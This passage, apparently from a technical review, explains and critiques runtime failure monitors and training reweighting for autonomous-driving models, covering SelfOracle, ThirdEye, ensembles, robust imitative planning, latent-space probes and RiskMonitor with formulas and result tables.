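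The team also varied how long before a failure the alarm had to come. Performance fell only slightly as this gap grew to 60 frames, or about six seconds, which is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 6 seconds". They warn that the test design may explain the small drop. Darkness, rain, snow and fog grew and faded smoothly over 60-second cycles, so conditions six seconds before a crash were already nearly as bad as at the crash. SelfOracle could therefore do well by detecting bad weather, but it would have no such build-up to detect before a sudden hazard, such as a ladder falling off a van.

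SelfOracle also never took control of the car. The team scored its alarms afterwards on recorded frames, so the results show that the warnings came in time, but not that acting on them would have prevented the crash.

A monitor that never changes can keep raising false alarms in light rain, even if the controller copes every time. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, proposed retraining the monitor on data collected while the car drives, with weights based on confidence. Retraining an autoencoder on rainy frames should lower their reconstruction error and stop the needless alarms. But a few drives that happened to go safely through thick fog could make fog look normal too, so the choice of frames and weights matters a great deal.

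### A faulty controller on a sunny road

An image autoencoder gives a frame the same score whichever controller is driving. Suppose a controller handles left-hand bends poorly because of mistakes in training. A left-hand bend in sunshine still looks familiar, so the reconstruction error stays low while the controller steers badly. The error may rise only once the car has drifted far enough for the view to become unusual, and by then there may be little time left to avoid a crash.

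Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, therefore built a monitor that examines the controller. It uses SmoothGrad, a method that estimates how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering output f. To smooth out erratic values, SmoothGrad averages the result over n copies of the image x with added random noise:

h(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f(x + noiseᵢ) / ∂x

The result is an attention map. In the team's example, attention concentrates on the edges of the lane during normal driving, but much of it has spread to the background a few seconds before a failure. ThirdEye gives each map a single score, which is either its average intensity, its average change since the previous frame, or the error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving. In the team's tests, ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of more than 350 failures, as much as three seconds ahead.

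The score based on change can miss some of the changes it is meant to detect. The paper's formula averages signed differences, so a rise in one part of the attention map cancels a fall in another. If attention moved from the road to the trees while its total stayed constant, the score would be zero.

Other monitors estimate the controller's epistemic uncertainty, its uncertainty from lack of relevant training. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested two ways of doing this with DAVE-2. A deep ensemble is the group of separately trained networks described earlier, and its score is the variance of their steering angles:

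u(x) = (1/N) Σₙ ( fₙ(x) − f̄(x) )²

where f̄(x) is the mean angle of the N networks. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a network's units at each step. If it stays on while the car drives, repeated runs on the same image give slightly different angles, and their variance serves as the score.

Grewal and colleagues compared these monitors with SelfOracle and ThirdEye on 265 failures from existing simulation datasets. Some happened in extreme weather and darkness, and others in moderate rain, fog or snow. The rest came from controllers that researchers had deliberately damaged, for example through poor training, and that then drove in sunshine. The comparison used the F3 score, which combines precision P and recall R but gives recall more influence:

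F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

The table shows F3 as a percentage, averaged over detection windows of one, two and three seconds before the failure.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty controller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 |

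Of these four, SelfOracle did best in extreme weather and worst with faulty controllers. In the faulty-controller tests, its recall was 82% one second before the failure and 41% three seconds before. This is consistent with SelfOracle responding mainly to the unusual views from a car that was already drifting. An earlier study in the same simulator found that three seconds of warning was enough at 30 miles an hour, so an alarm one second before the failure may be too late.

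A high F3 can come with many false alarms. ThirdEye's F3 of 66 in extreme weather combines a recall of 94% with a precision of 19%, so about four in five of its alarms were wrong. The ten-network ensemble had a precision of 42% there, and an ensemble of 50 networks reached 100% precision and recall. It's also unclear which drives the false alarms came from, because one passage of the paper describes counting them in sunny drives and another describes measuring precision in abnormal conditions.

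### How far to trust the comparison

Grewal and colleagues report results for each monitor at its best threshold. The thresholds were set for an expected false alarm rate in normal driving of 5% for ThirdEye, 1% for SelfOracle and Monte Carlo dropout, and 0.1% for the ensembles. They chose these thresholds, the best dropout rate and the number of runs after seeing the results on the same failures. An engineer has to fix a threshold before the failures happen and should expect somewhat lower scores. This probably matters least for the ensembles, which did well at every threshold in the study.

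A bigger problem is that the ensembles never drove the car. The team trained new networks and ran them on images recorded while other networks were driving. In the faulty-controller tests, every member of the ensemble was a sound network, since the team kept only those that could complete several laps without trouble. Their disagreement must therefore have come from something in the images rather than from the fault itself, perhaps because the faulty controller had carried the car to positions that were rare in training.

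The ensemble's score of 95 therefore shows that a group of healthy networks can supervise a different, faulty one, but not that an ensemble can detect its own faults. If wrong steering labels caused the fault, ten copies trained on those labels could all agree on the wrong angle. The weather scores have a similar but milder limitation, because an ensemble that drove the car itself might fail in different places.

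All these failures also come from lane-keeping on empty tracks. Grewal and colleagues expect that urban driving would require changes to the methods.

Running multiple networks was practical in these tests. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. But each network occupied only about 4.7 megabytes, and modern driving models can be far larger. In *WZPlanner*, a study of driving through roadworks, Sahu, Qian and colleagues (2026) timed SimLingo, a vision-language driving model with about 1.4 billion parameters, at 727 milliseconds per image. Running ten copies of it would be a serious engineering problem.

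### Using disagreement to choose a plan

A monitor that only raises alarms leaves open what the car should do next. Robust imitative planning, which Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, introduced, uses an ensemble to choose the path as well. Each network k learns a probability distribution qₖ(y | x) over the paths y that an expert might drive in scene x. The planner then searches for the path

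y* = arg max over y of [ minₖ log qₖ(y | x) + log p(G | y) ]

The second term favours paths that end near the goal G. The first scores a path by the network that considers it least likely, so one strong objection is enough to rule it out. A less cautious version replaces the minimum with the average. Suppose three paths lead equally close to the goal and three networks give them these log-likelihoods:

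| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −1 | −3 | −14 | −14 | −6 |
| Path B | −10 | −1 | −4 | −10 | −5 |
| Path C | −4 | −4 | −5 | −5 | −4.3 |

Network 1 alone would choose A, and network 2 alone would choose B. C has the highest minimum score and the highest average across the networks, and no network gives it a very low score.

The alarm is the variance of the log-likelihoods across the networks, which is about 33 for path A and 0.2 for path C. If the variance of the chosen path is above a threshold, an adaptive version of the method switches to an expert's path and adds that path to the training data. This resembles DAgger, described earlier, except that the expert only has to help when the variance is high.

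Filos and colleagues trained their models on drives by CARLA's built-in autopilot in one simulated town, Town01. They then tested the models on CARNOVEL, a benchmark of road types missing from that town, such as roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles. The table shows the percentage of drives that reached their destination without an infraction for each way the planner combined the networks' scores.

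| Scene | One network | Highest score | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Busy town | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 |

The planner in the highest-score column uses the same ensemble but accepts a path if any single network scores it highly. At roundabouts it did worse than one network alone, so the improvement comes from combining the networks cautiously, not simply from having more of them. Some of the differences are uncertain because the standard errors for unusual turns range from 9 to 14 percentage points. The gain at roundabouts is clearer, but the best version still failed there more than half the time.

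Limiting the planner to 64 typical paths from the training data made it 20 times faster. It did just as well in familiar scenes, but the paths were useless in unfamiliar ones.

For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The variance across the ensemble was a useful warning, but the likelihood from a single network was not. Nalisnick and colleagues also found, in experiments on images, that a single model's likelihood was an unreliable sign of unfamiliar data.

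Calling an expert also helped, and on the hardest CARNOVEL scenes the success rate rose as the autopilot supplied more demonstrations. But the method needs many demonstrations, and learning from new scenes can make the model forget old ones. The expert was also a program that could take over at once, which a distracted person in a real car might not manage. Filos and colleagues set the alarm threshold by how many failures the alarm may miss, whereas SelfOracle's depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. Their approach is closer to what a safety engineer wants, but it requires a validation set with enough failures.

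### Current planners in unfamiliar towns

Newer planners still perform much worse in towns they weren't trained on. Sahu and colleagues trained a planner for roadworks on about 126,000 images from two CARLA towns, Town01 and Town10. In an open-loop test, its average displacement error was 0.08 metres in those towns and 0.61 metres in four others. Its F1 score for finding the edges of the roadworks fell from about 0.72 to 0.17.

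Part of that fall came from the confidence threshold for reporting an edge. In Town02, the hardest of the new towns, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.03 raised F1 from 0.08 to 0.36, although the predicted edges hadn't changed. The network had found many edges correctly but assigned them too little confidence. A failure monitor with a threshold set on familiar roads could go wrong in a similar way.

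In closed-loop tests, the version with both camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) completed 48 drives in Town10 without a collision. It had 47 collisions in 180 drives through the other five towns, four of which were new to it. Its driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for infractions, changed much less, falling from 69 in Town10 to about 63 elsewhere. One reason may be that a separate rule-based lidar system slows or stops the car when something is in the way.

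Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the collisions. Town02 and Town05 supplied less than a third of the routes but 77% of the collisions that Sahu and colleagues analysed. Town03 and Town04 were just as new to the planner but much safer. Some towns are harder to drive in, and Town02 has particularly complex turns. Comparisons with the other planners in the study can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, because the towns were held out only from the team's own model.

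*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) removes some of these complications by testing on empty roads at clear noon. The network is trained in Town05 and Town06 and tested in Town03 and Town04. Part of the training makes it harder to tell from the network's internal features which training town an image shows. The paper acknowledges that hiding the difference between two known towns doesn't prove that the features will work in other towns.

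### New scenes in the same place

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids the problem of harder towns by pairing routes. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of CARLA's Town13 with the same traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other a new variation on it. The 100 pairs cover 17 types of new scene. On average, the success rates of seven recent driving models were 22.8% lower in relative terms on the new scenes, or about 15 percentage points. SimLingo fell from 79% to 55%. A rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world succeeded on 95% of the new routes, so nearly all of them were possible to drive.

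The size of the drop depended on what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues scored the four strongest models out of 100, using the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate. This combined score fell by 7% when the models had to brake for something unfamiliar, such as an animal where CARLA normally has a pedestrian. It fell by 34% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and by 54% when they needed behaviour that was rare in training, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. In such cases the models usually kept following the lane.

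Some of these failures would probably be hard for the monitors described above to catch. In one scene, a wall blocks the road, usually printed with a life-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. Gerstenecker and colleagues didn't test any monitors, but an autoencoder trained on road scenes might reconstruct the photograph accurately, and the members of an ensemble might all predict driving straight on.

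The text a model generates to describe its driving may be no better as a warning. When a group of pedestrians walked along the lane, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases, and its text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

Other failures did not involve the camera. PlanT 2.0, one of the four models, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. When the team removed the traffic cones from a set of roadworks but left the large warning sign, the model's score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to the cones, even though it also received the position of the obstacle itself.

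## Predicting a planner's errors from its internal features

Most monitors in the simulator tests used the camera image or the disagreement between several networks. A planner also computes thousands of internal numbers as it turns an image into a path, and these may contain signs of errors that are hard to find in the image or the path. Several teams have built monitors that use these numbers and can often predict errors, but a 2026 audit of two driving models found that monitors without access to the internal numbers did at least as well.

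### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to a wrong output. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f is the model and Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x. Retraining the model changes its scope, whereas an input's familiarity depends only on the training data.

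To measure the difference between detecting unfamiliar images and detecting mistakes, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector for image classifiers. They knew which test images were unfamiliar, so they flagged exactly those and counted how many of the classifier's mistakes this caught. In the easiest tests, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects absent from training, which the classifier was bound to get wrong. The detector still missed more than 7% of all mistakes in most of these tests, because the classifier also got some familiar images wrong. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or otherwise altered versions of familiar ones.

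Those altered images also show how vague the word "unfamiliar" is. As the team brightened test photographs in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, with no obvious point at which the photographs became out-of-distribution. The choice of detection target also affected which of six published monitors performed best.

Some of a model's own training data can be outside its scope. One of the classifiers got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple monitor raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, at almost the same precision.

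A planner has no single correct answer, because several paths may be safe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which studies camera-based aircraft landing, defines a model's scope more loosely, as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This definition requires deciding what is acceptable, and for driving that decision has a large effect on the results.

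### Three claims to test

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested three separate claims:

- A model makes more errors when its internal features are unusual.
- A small network trained on examples of failure can predict errors from those features.
- The features improve a monitor that already has the car's motion and the model's output.

They mainly studied VAD, an end-to-end planner that converts camera images into bird's-eye-view features and plans the car's position at six moments over the next three seconds. They ran it on nuScenes recordings. A frame counted as a failure if the plan's average displacement error (ADE) was above 2 metres, or if the plan hit another road user and the human driver's path did not. VAD failed on 1,606 of 5,119 validation frames (31.4%). Most of these failures would not have been crashes, since ADE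 also penalises safe plans that differ from the human driver's path.

### Do errors go with unusual features?

To measure how unusual a frame's features were, Advani and colleagues built a density model, which estimates how common such features were in training. They first averaged VAD's bird's-eye-view features over the whole area, which left 256 numbers per frame, and put these on a common scale. Principal component analysis (PCA) then found the directions in which the training frames varied most, and the team kept the top 128. Finally, they fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves:

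p(z) = Σₖ wₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here z is the compressed list of features, and wₖ, μₖ and Σₖ are the weight, centre and spread of curve k. The novelty score is −log p(z).

A mixture model can detect frames that fall in gaps between clusters, which a distance from the average would miss. Suppose a single feature clusters around −3 in city driving and around +3 on motorways, with equal weights and a variance of 1 in each cluster. A frame with the value 0 lies at the overall average, but its novelty score is 5.4, compared with 1.6 for a frame at +3. However, if a scene is unusual only in a direction that PCA discarded, its score will look normal.

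For VAD, this score was almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.526 for the bird's-eye-view features and 0.500, exactly chance, for the front-camera features. Advani and colleagues report no novelty score for the planning features, which are closer to the model's output.

The method worked better on LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes using seven cameras. A frame counted as a failure if the Chamfer distance between the predicted and real lanes averaged more than 0.5 metres. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point on one curve to the nearest point on the other, taken in both directions. Novelty in the bird's-eye-view features predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.729. The 16% of frames that the monitor flagged had a mean error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest.

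The difference between the two models is hard to explain. The LaneSegNet features kept some information about position, because the team averaged them separately over four quarters of the area. But LaneSegNet still had an AUROC of 0.636 when the team averaged over each whole camera image. The type of error may matter more, because lane drawing depends on what the cameras can see, whereas VAD's failures often depend on how fast the human driver chose to go.

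More elaborate density models can separate rare from common scenes quite well. Wang, Zhou and colleagues, in *REDOUBT*, a monitor presented in 2025, use flow matching, described earlier for Alpamayo, to learn a gradual transformation between a simple distribution and the distribution of a planner's features. To score a feature list z₁, they run the flow backwards to its starting point z₀ and calculate

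log p(z₁) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·u_t(z_t) dt

where p₀ is the simple distribution and u_t is the direction and speed of the flow at time t. The integral corrects for the way the flow spreads points out, which lowers their density, or squeezes them together.

They tested this on nuPlan, a large driving dataset, with four planners that receive object positions and a map instead of camera images. They counted the more common half of nuPlan's 73 scenario types, which make up 95% of the data, as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar. Combined with the planner's confidence, the density score distinguished familiar from unfamiliar scenarios with an average AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, depending on the test mode. The Mahalanobis distance described earlier scored 0.73 to 0.75.

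However, this tests how well rare scenes are detected, not bad plans. REDOUBT has a separate part that predicts unsafe plans, and its average AUROC for collisions that were the planner's fault was lower, at 0.73 to 0.76. Wang and colleagues report that the two parts together catch 90.5% of potentially unsafe situations, but they count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even if the planner drove through it without a violation. Unfamiliar scenes without a violation made up 10.7 of the 90.5 percentage points, while violations in familiar scenes made up only 1.2. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that flagged everything would catch 100%.

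### Feature distances on robot arms

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) shows that feature distances also work on vision-language-action models, but tests them only on robot arms. The models plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. For each step in the sequence, the detector takes the features just before the model's last layer and calculates their squared Mahalanobis distance from the training average for that step. The novelty score is the largest of these distances. The models generate movements from random noise, which also affects the features, so the detector uses the same noise every time to make the score change only with what the robot observes.

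A second detector, which uses no internal features, compares each new plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet carried out, since a failing robot often keeps changing its plan. In tests of two models on a simulated benchmark, this consistency check had an average precision (the mean precision across all levels of recall) of 0.96 and 0.75, compared with 0.87 and 0.64 for the feature distance. The feature distance tended to raise the alarm earlier, so the complete system raises an alarm if either detector does. The complete system added at most about 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

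Driving models also replan continually, so a similar check could run in a car. But it might work less well there, because a sudden change of plan can be the right response to another driver. VLA-FAIL can also miss failures where the features look normal and the plans stay consistent, such as when a robot confidently ignores its instructions. It could likewise miss a planner that steadily follows its lane towards a blocked road.

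### Learning from examples of failure

A density model learns only from ordinary data, without examples of failure. A supervised probe is a small network that takes a model's frozen features as input and learns from labelled examples to predict whether the model failed. For VAD, Advani and colleagues used a probe with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. It took the 512 planning features from which VAD computes its path and predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.844.

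That is far above the 0.526 for novelty, but the two monitors used different methods and features from different parts of VAD. LaneSegNet allows a fairer comparison. On the same bird's-eye-view features, a probe raised the AUROC from 0.729 to 0.773, and adding image features raised it to 0.780.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool were already predicting failures this way in 2018. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, they trained a driving model on recordings from Switzerland to predict speed and steering from camera images and the car's recent motion. They then trained a second network, of nearly the same design, to predict whether the driving model would depart from the human's driving within the next two seconds. In the loosest of their three definitions, a failure was an error of at least 10 degrees at the steering wheel or 5 kilometres an hour in speed.

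The team then calculated how many failures would remain if a person took over at the moments with the highest predicted risk. For the same amount of human driving, this left fewer failures than handing over at regular intervals or when dropout, the uncertainty method described earlier, gave the highest uncertainty.

Hecker and colleagues divided their recordings into three equal parts, one to train the driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. A driving model makes unusually small errors on its own training data, so a predictor trained on the same data would have too few realistic failures to learn from. The later nuScenes studies did not separate the two training sets. Advani and colleagues, for example, trained their probes on the nuScenes training recordings, which VAD had also learned from. This overlap could have weakened all their trained monitors, and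 it may have hurt those based on internal features most, because those features may differ between recordings VAD was trained on and new ones.

### Recognising a turn instead of an error

Many of the 2018 model's failures happened at intersections. The model received no route, so it could not determine which way the driver would turn. A failure predictor could therefore score well by detecting intersections, even if it could not distinguish good decisions from bad ones there.

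Advani and colleagues found a similar problem with VAD. In one test, they counted a plan as a failure if its direction in the final second differed from the human's by more than 10 degrees. The probe on planning features reached an AUROC of 0.910, but a monitor given only the navigation command, such as "turn left", reached 0.795. Direction errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so knowing that the car is about to turn is enough for a good score.

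This effect can be strong. Suppose a planner fails on 2% of 800 straight frames and 30% of 200 turning frames. A monitor that gives every turning frame the same high score and every straight frame the same low one has an AUROC of about 0.82, although it can't rank one turn above another.

Advani and colleagues found that every monitor performed close to chance at predicting direction errors on strongly curved paths, where those errors were most common. Performance also fell on these paths for sideways errors of more than 1 metre, but by less, with the best monitor's AUROC dropping to about 0.70. These sideways errors occurred in 25% of frames on nearly straight paths and 53% on strongly curved ones. A car that used such a monitor might hand control back at every sharp bend.

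### Do the features add anything?

A probe's good score doesn't show that the monitor needs the planner's internal features, because the same information might be available outside them. To test this, Advani and colleagues first trained a monitor on only 24 numbers: three for the navigation command, nine for the car's own motion and twelve for the coordinates of the planned path. They then trained the same type of network on those numbers plus the 512 planning features, and compared the two monitors on the same frames. The table shows their results for VAD, with failure defined as an ADE above 2 metres or a collision.

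| Information used | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features, novelty | 0.500 | 0.312 |
| Bird's-eye-view features, novelty | 0.526 | 0.320 |
| Car's motion and command | 0.753 | 0.546 |
| Planned path and command | 0.815 | 0.666 |
| Planning features | 0.844 | 0.712 |
| Car's motion, command and planned path | 0.900 | 0.839 |
| All of these except the novelty scores | 0.890 | 0.823 |

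The planning features did better than the car's motion or the planned path alone, so using only one of these as the baseline would have made internal access look valuable. But the motion, command and path together did better than the planning features, and adding the features to them lowered the score slightly, from 0.900 to 0.890. This drop doesn't mean that the features contain nothing useful, because a small network with 512 extra inputs can easily learn accidental patterns from its training data.

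Advani and colleagues also measured what would happen if the car rejected the 20% of plans that a monitor rated riskiest. The failure rate would fall from 31.4% of all plans to 17.1% of the kept plans with the 24-number monitor, 20.0% with the probe on planning features, and 17.6% with the combined monitor. Even a perfect monitor could only have reached 14.2%, because there were more failures than rejected plans, so the 24-number monitor was quite close to the limit.

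Part of its success comes from the fact that ADE tends to increase with speed. If a plan follows the right line but is 10% too slow, its ADE over the six planned positions is about 2.4 metres at 50 kilometres an hour, which counts as a failure, but only 0.5 metres at 10 kilometres an hour. A monitor that knows the car's speed can therefore predict many failures without any information about the scene. Timing errors were also much more common than sideways ones. After three seconds, 79% of VAD's plans were more than 1 metre too far ahead or behind, while 32% were more than 1 metre off to the side.

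The team therefore repeated the comparison with other definitions of failure. Two of these were passing within 1 metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, and touching the edge of the road when the human driver did not. Both depend on the positions of objects or road edges, which the 24-number monitor does not receive.

| Definition of failure | Planning features | Motion, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
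| ADE above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Sideways error above 1 m | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Direction error above 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touching the road edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

The planning features brought no statistically clear improvement in any of the combined tests. For close passes, the main evidence is that the two separate monitors did about equally well. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison can't show whether two monitors would do better together, because they might catch different failures.

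The result for LaneSegNet was similar. A monitor that used only the predicted lanes had an AUROC of 0.825, and adding internal features lowered it to 0.811. The 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −0.035 to +0.008. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027. A small benefit is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely with this type of monitor.

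A different type of probe might do better. VAD computes its path from the planning features, so those features must contain most of the information in the path. The probe still did worse than a monitor given the path and the car's motion, perhaps partly because the probe was a small network. Advani and colleagues deliberately kept their probes lightweight, and they studied only two models. The VAD tests were open-loop. In the LaneSegNet tests, lanes that the model missed entirely did not count as errors.

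### Predicting collisions

Collision prediction provides the most direct evidence for internal features. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RiskMonitor, which predicts whether a plan will lead to a collision, defined as the car coming within 1 metre of another road user. By that definition, 7% to 8% of plans from the four planners tested on nuScenes led to a collision.

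One version of RiskMonitor uses only the planner's tokens, which are lists of internal features. One token represents the car's own plan, and each of the others represents a nearby road user. An attention layer combines the tokens, learning how much weight to give each road user. The other version also receives the distances between the car's planned path and the path the planner predicts for each road user. Adding these distances raised the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.907 for VAD and also raised it for the other three planners.

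This experiment reverses the approach of Advani and colleagues, who added internal features to visible outputs. It shows that the predicted paths are useful even when a monitor already has the tokens. But Xiong and colleagues didn't train a monitor on the distances alone, so their results can't show whether the tokens were necessary. A fixed rule that checked whether the predicted paths overlapped had about the same average precision as the monitor with only tokens. The rule's alarms were usually correct, but it gave a score of zero to roughly half of the collisions.

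The two studies also differ on how well VAD's tokens predict close passes. RiskMonitor's token version scored 0.851, while a similar attention model that Advani and colleagues trained on VAD's tokens scored 0.697. The studies defined close passes differently and used different training methods, so it's hard to say which score is more representative. If the higher one is, the audit may have underestimated how well the tokens predict close passes. But the audit's 24 numbers also didn't include the paths VAD already predicts for other road users, and a monitor that used those might do better too.

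General measures of uncertainty did poorly here. Xiong and colleagues trained five-member ensembles for two of the planners, and the spread of their planned endpoints predicted collisions with AUROCs of only 0.60 and 0.63. Ensembles did much better in the lane-keeping simulations described earlier. In Xiong and colleagues' ensembles, however, all five members shared a perception network, so an object it missed was missing for all of them.

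RiskMonitor can also miss collisions with objects that the planner hasn't detected, which made up between 11% and 21% of the collisions. For a planner called UniAD, the better version of RiskMonitor caught 79% of the collisions with detected objects but only 18% of those with undetected ones, at a threshold that gave false alarms on 10% of safe frames. For another planner, VAD, it did about equally well on both.

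Unlike the audit, this study included a closed-loop test. Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor to UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images of dangerous situations from real recordings. The car braked to a stop when the estimated risk passed a threshold. This lowered the collision rate from 64% to 24% with tokens and distances, 27% with tokens alone and 33% with the fixed rule. In head-on situations, the version with only tokens collided in 44% of runs, compared with 56% for the version with tokens and distances and 82% for the rule. The tokens may therefore contain information that the rule doesn't capture, but the head-on tests used only five recorded scenes.

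Every situation in that simulator was dangerous, so the test couldn't measure how often RiskMonitor would make a car brake for no reason. The nuScenes recordings give some idea. With one false alarm every two minutes, the better version of RiskMonitor caught between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it caught 71% to 84%. Xiong and colleagues consider one false alarm an hour a more realistic target for a real car, but their 50 minutes of test recordings were too short to measure a rate that low.

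## Giving rare driving situations more weight in training

Reweighting aims to improve the planner's driving by making rare frames count for more during training, whereas a failure monitor can only warn that the planner is about to go wrong. Training for the 2018 VAE controller used latent variables to measure how rare a frame was, while most recent driving models rely on simpler signals, such as how hard the recorded driver braked. Reweighting has improved driving in several tests, but it has also made driving worse when the extra weight went to the wrong frames.

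### Weighting the loss or resampling the data

Suppose again that hard braking makes up 2% of frames, and that an engineer wants it to count for half of the training. The engineer can multiply each frame's loss by a weight equal to its group's target share divided by its actual share. Braking frames then get a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and ordinary frames get 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. Alternatively, the engineer can resample the data, repeating braking frames or leaving out ordinary ones until half of the training frames show braking.

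Both methods aim at the same average loss, as An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show. If two groups have actual shares f₁ and f₂, target shares a₁ and a₂, and losses V₁ and V₂, the weighted loss is

f₁ (a₁/f₁) V₁ + f₂ (a₂/f₂) V₂ = a₁V₁ + a₂V₂

and the right-hand side is also the loss on the resampled data. But training takes many small steps, each based on a few random frames. The average step is the same under both methods, while the variance is not. For one network parameter, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two losses. The variance for a single random frame is then

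resampling: a₁g₁² + a₂g₂² − (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂)²

weighting: (a₁²/f₁)g₁² + (a₂²/f₂)g₂² − (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂)²

If the two groups pull the parameter in opposite directions, with g₁ = −1 and g₂ = 1, the variance in the braking example is 1 with resampling and about 12.8 with weighting. The variance is higher with weighting because 36% of 50-frame batches contain no braking frame, and each braking frame in the other batches has 25 times its normal influence.

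High variance limits how large the training steps can be. An and colleagues built a toy problem with one parameter and two minima. The better minimum belonged to a group that supplied 10% of the data (f₂) but should have counted for 60% (a₂). Their stability conditions imply that training stays near this minimum at learning rates up to 2 with resampling, but only up to 2f₂/a₂, or 0.33, with weighting. At a rate of 0.5, the weighted run left the better minimum within a few steps, while the resampled run stayed close to it.

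They also trained a small network to predict Californian house prices from unbalanced data. Compared with ordinary training, weighting lowered the mean squared error by 10% to 13% and resampling lowered it by 23%. With resampling, though, a network trained repeatedly on the same few hundred braking frames may memorise them, and leaving out ordinary frames discards information.

### Resampling by latent variables

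Bojarski's team at NVIDIA had already included extra frames of curves in its training data, which are easy to find from the steering angle. No similar label identifies snow or a car in the next lane, so Amini and colleagues used all 25 latent variables of their VAE, including the one for steering, to decide which frames were rare.

In every epoch (one round of training), their program runs all the training images through the encoder and makes a separate histogram for each latent variable. It then draws a new subset of the data, keeping each image x with a probability proportional to

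W(x) ∝ ∏ᵢ 1 / ( Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ(x)) + α )

Here zᵢ(x) is the image's value for latent variable i, and Q̂ᵢ is the share of training images in the same bin of that variable's histogram. The constant α limits the boost for rare values.

Take a single variable with two bins that hold 90% and 10% of the images. With α = 0.01, the weights are 1/0.91 ≈ 1.10 and 1/0.11 ≈ 9.09, so the rare bin's share of the subset becomes

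(0.1 × 9.09) / (0.1 × 9.09 + 0.9 × 1.10) ≈ 48%

With α = 1, the weights are much closer together and the rare share rises only to about 16%.

The size of the subset also limits the boost, because the rule keeps or drops images but never repeats them. For a bin with 10% of the images to make up 48% of the subset, the program would have to keep only about 21% of the dataset. Amini and colleagues kept 50%, so such a bin could make up at most 20% of their subset.

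The team used separate histograms because a joint one with ten bins per variable would have 10²⁵ cells and be far too sparse. But separate histograms can't detect a rare combination of common features. Suppose half the images show rain and half show a bend, but only 5% show a bend in the rain. For both variables, every image falls in a bin that holds half the images, so all of them get the same weight and wet bends still make up 5% of the subset.

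The opposite problem arises if two variables capture the same feature. If the bins hold 90% and 10% of the images and α = 0.01, multiplying the two identical factors would raise the rare images' share to 88%, provided the program dropped enough common images. The KL term in the VAE's loss discourages such duplication but doesn't rule it out.

Multiplying 25 factors can also make the weights extreme. Suppose one image falls in a 10% bin for every variable and another falls in a 20% bin for every variable. With α = 0.01, each factor differs by only 0.21/0.11 ≈ 1.9, but the product differs by a factor of about 10 million. With α = 1, the product differs by a factor of about 9. The weights therefore depend heavily on α, but the paper's description of the rule gives no value for it. Images that are unusual in every respect may also be camera faults, which would be of little use to emphasize in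 training.

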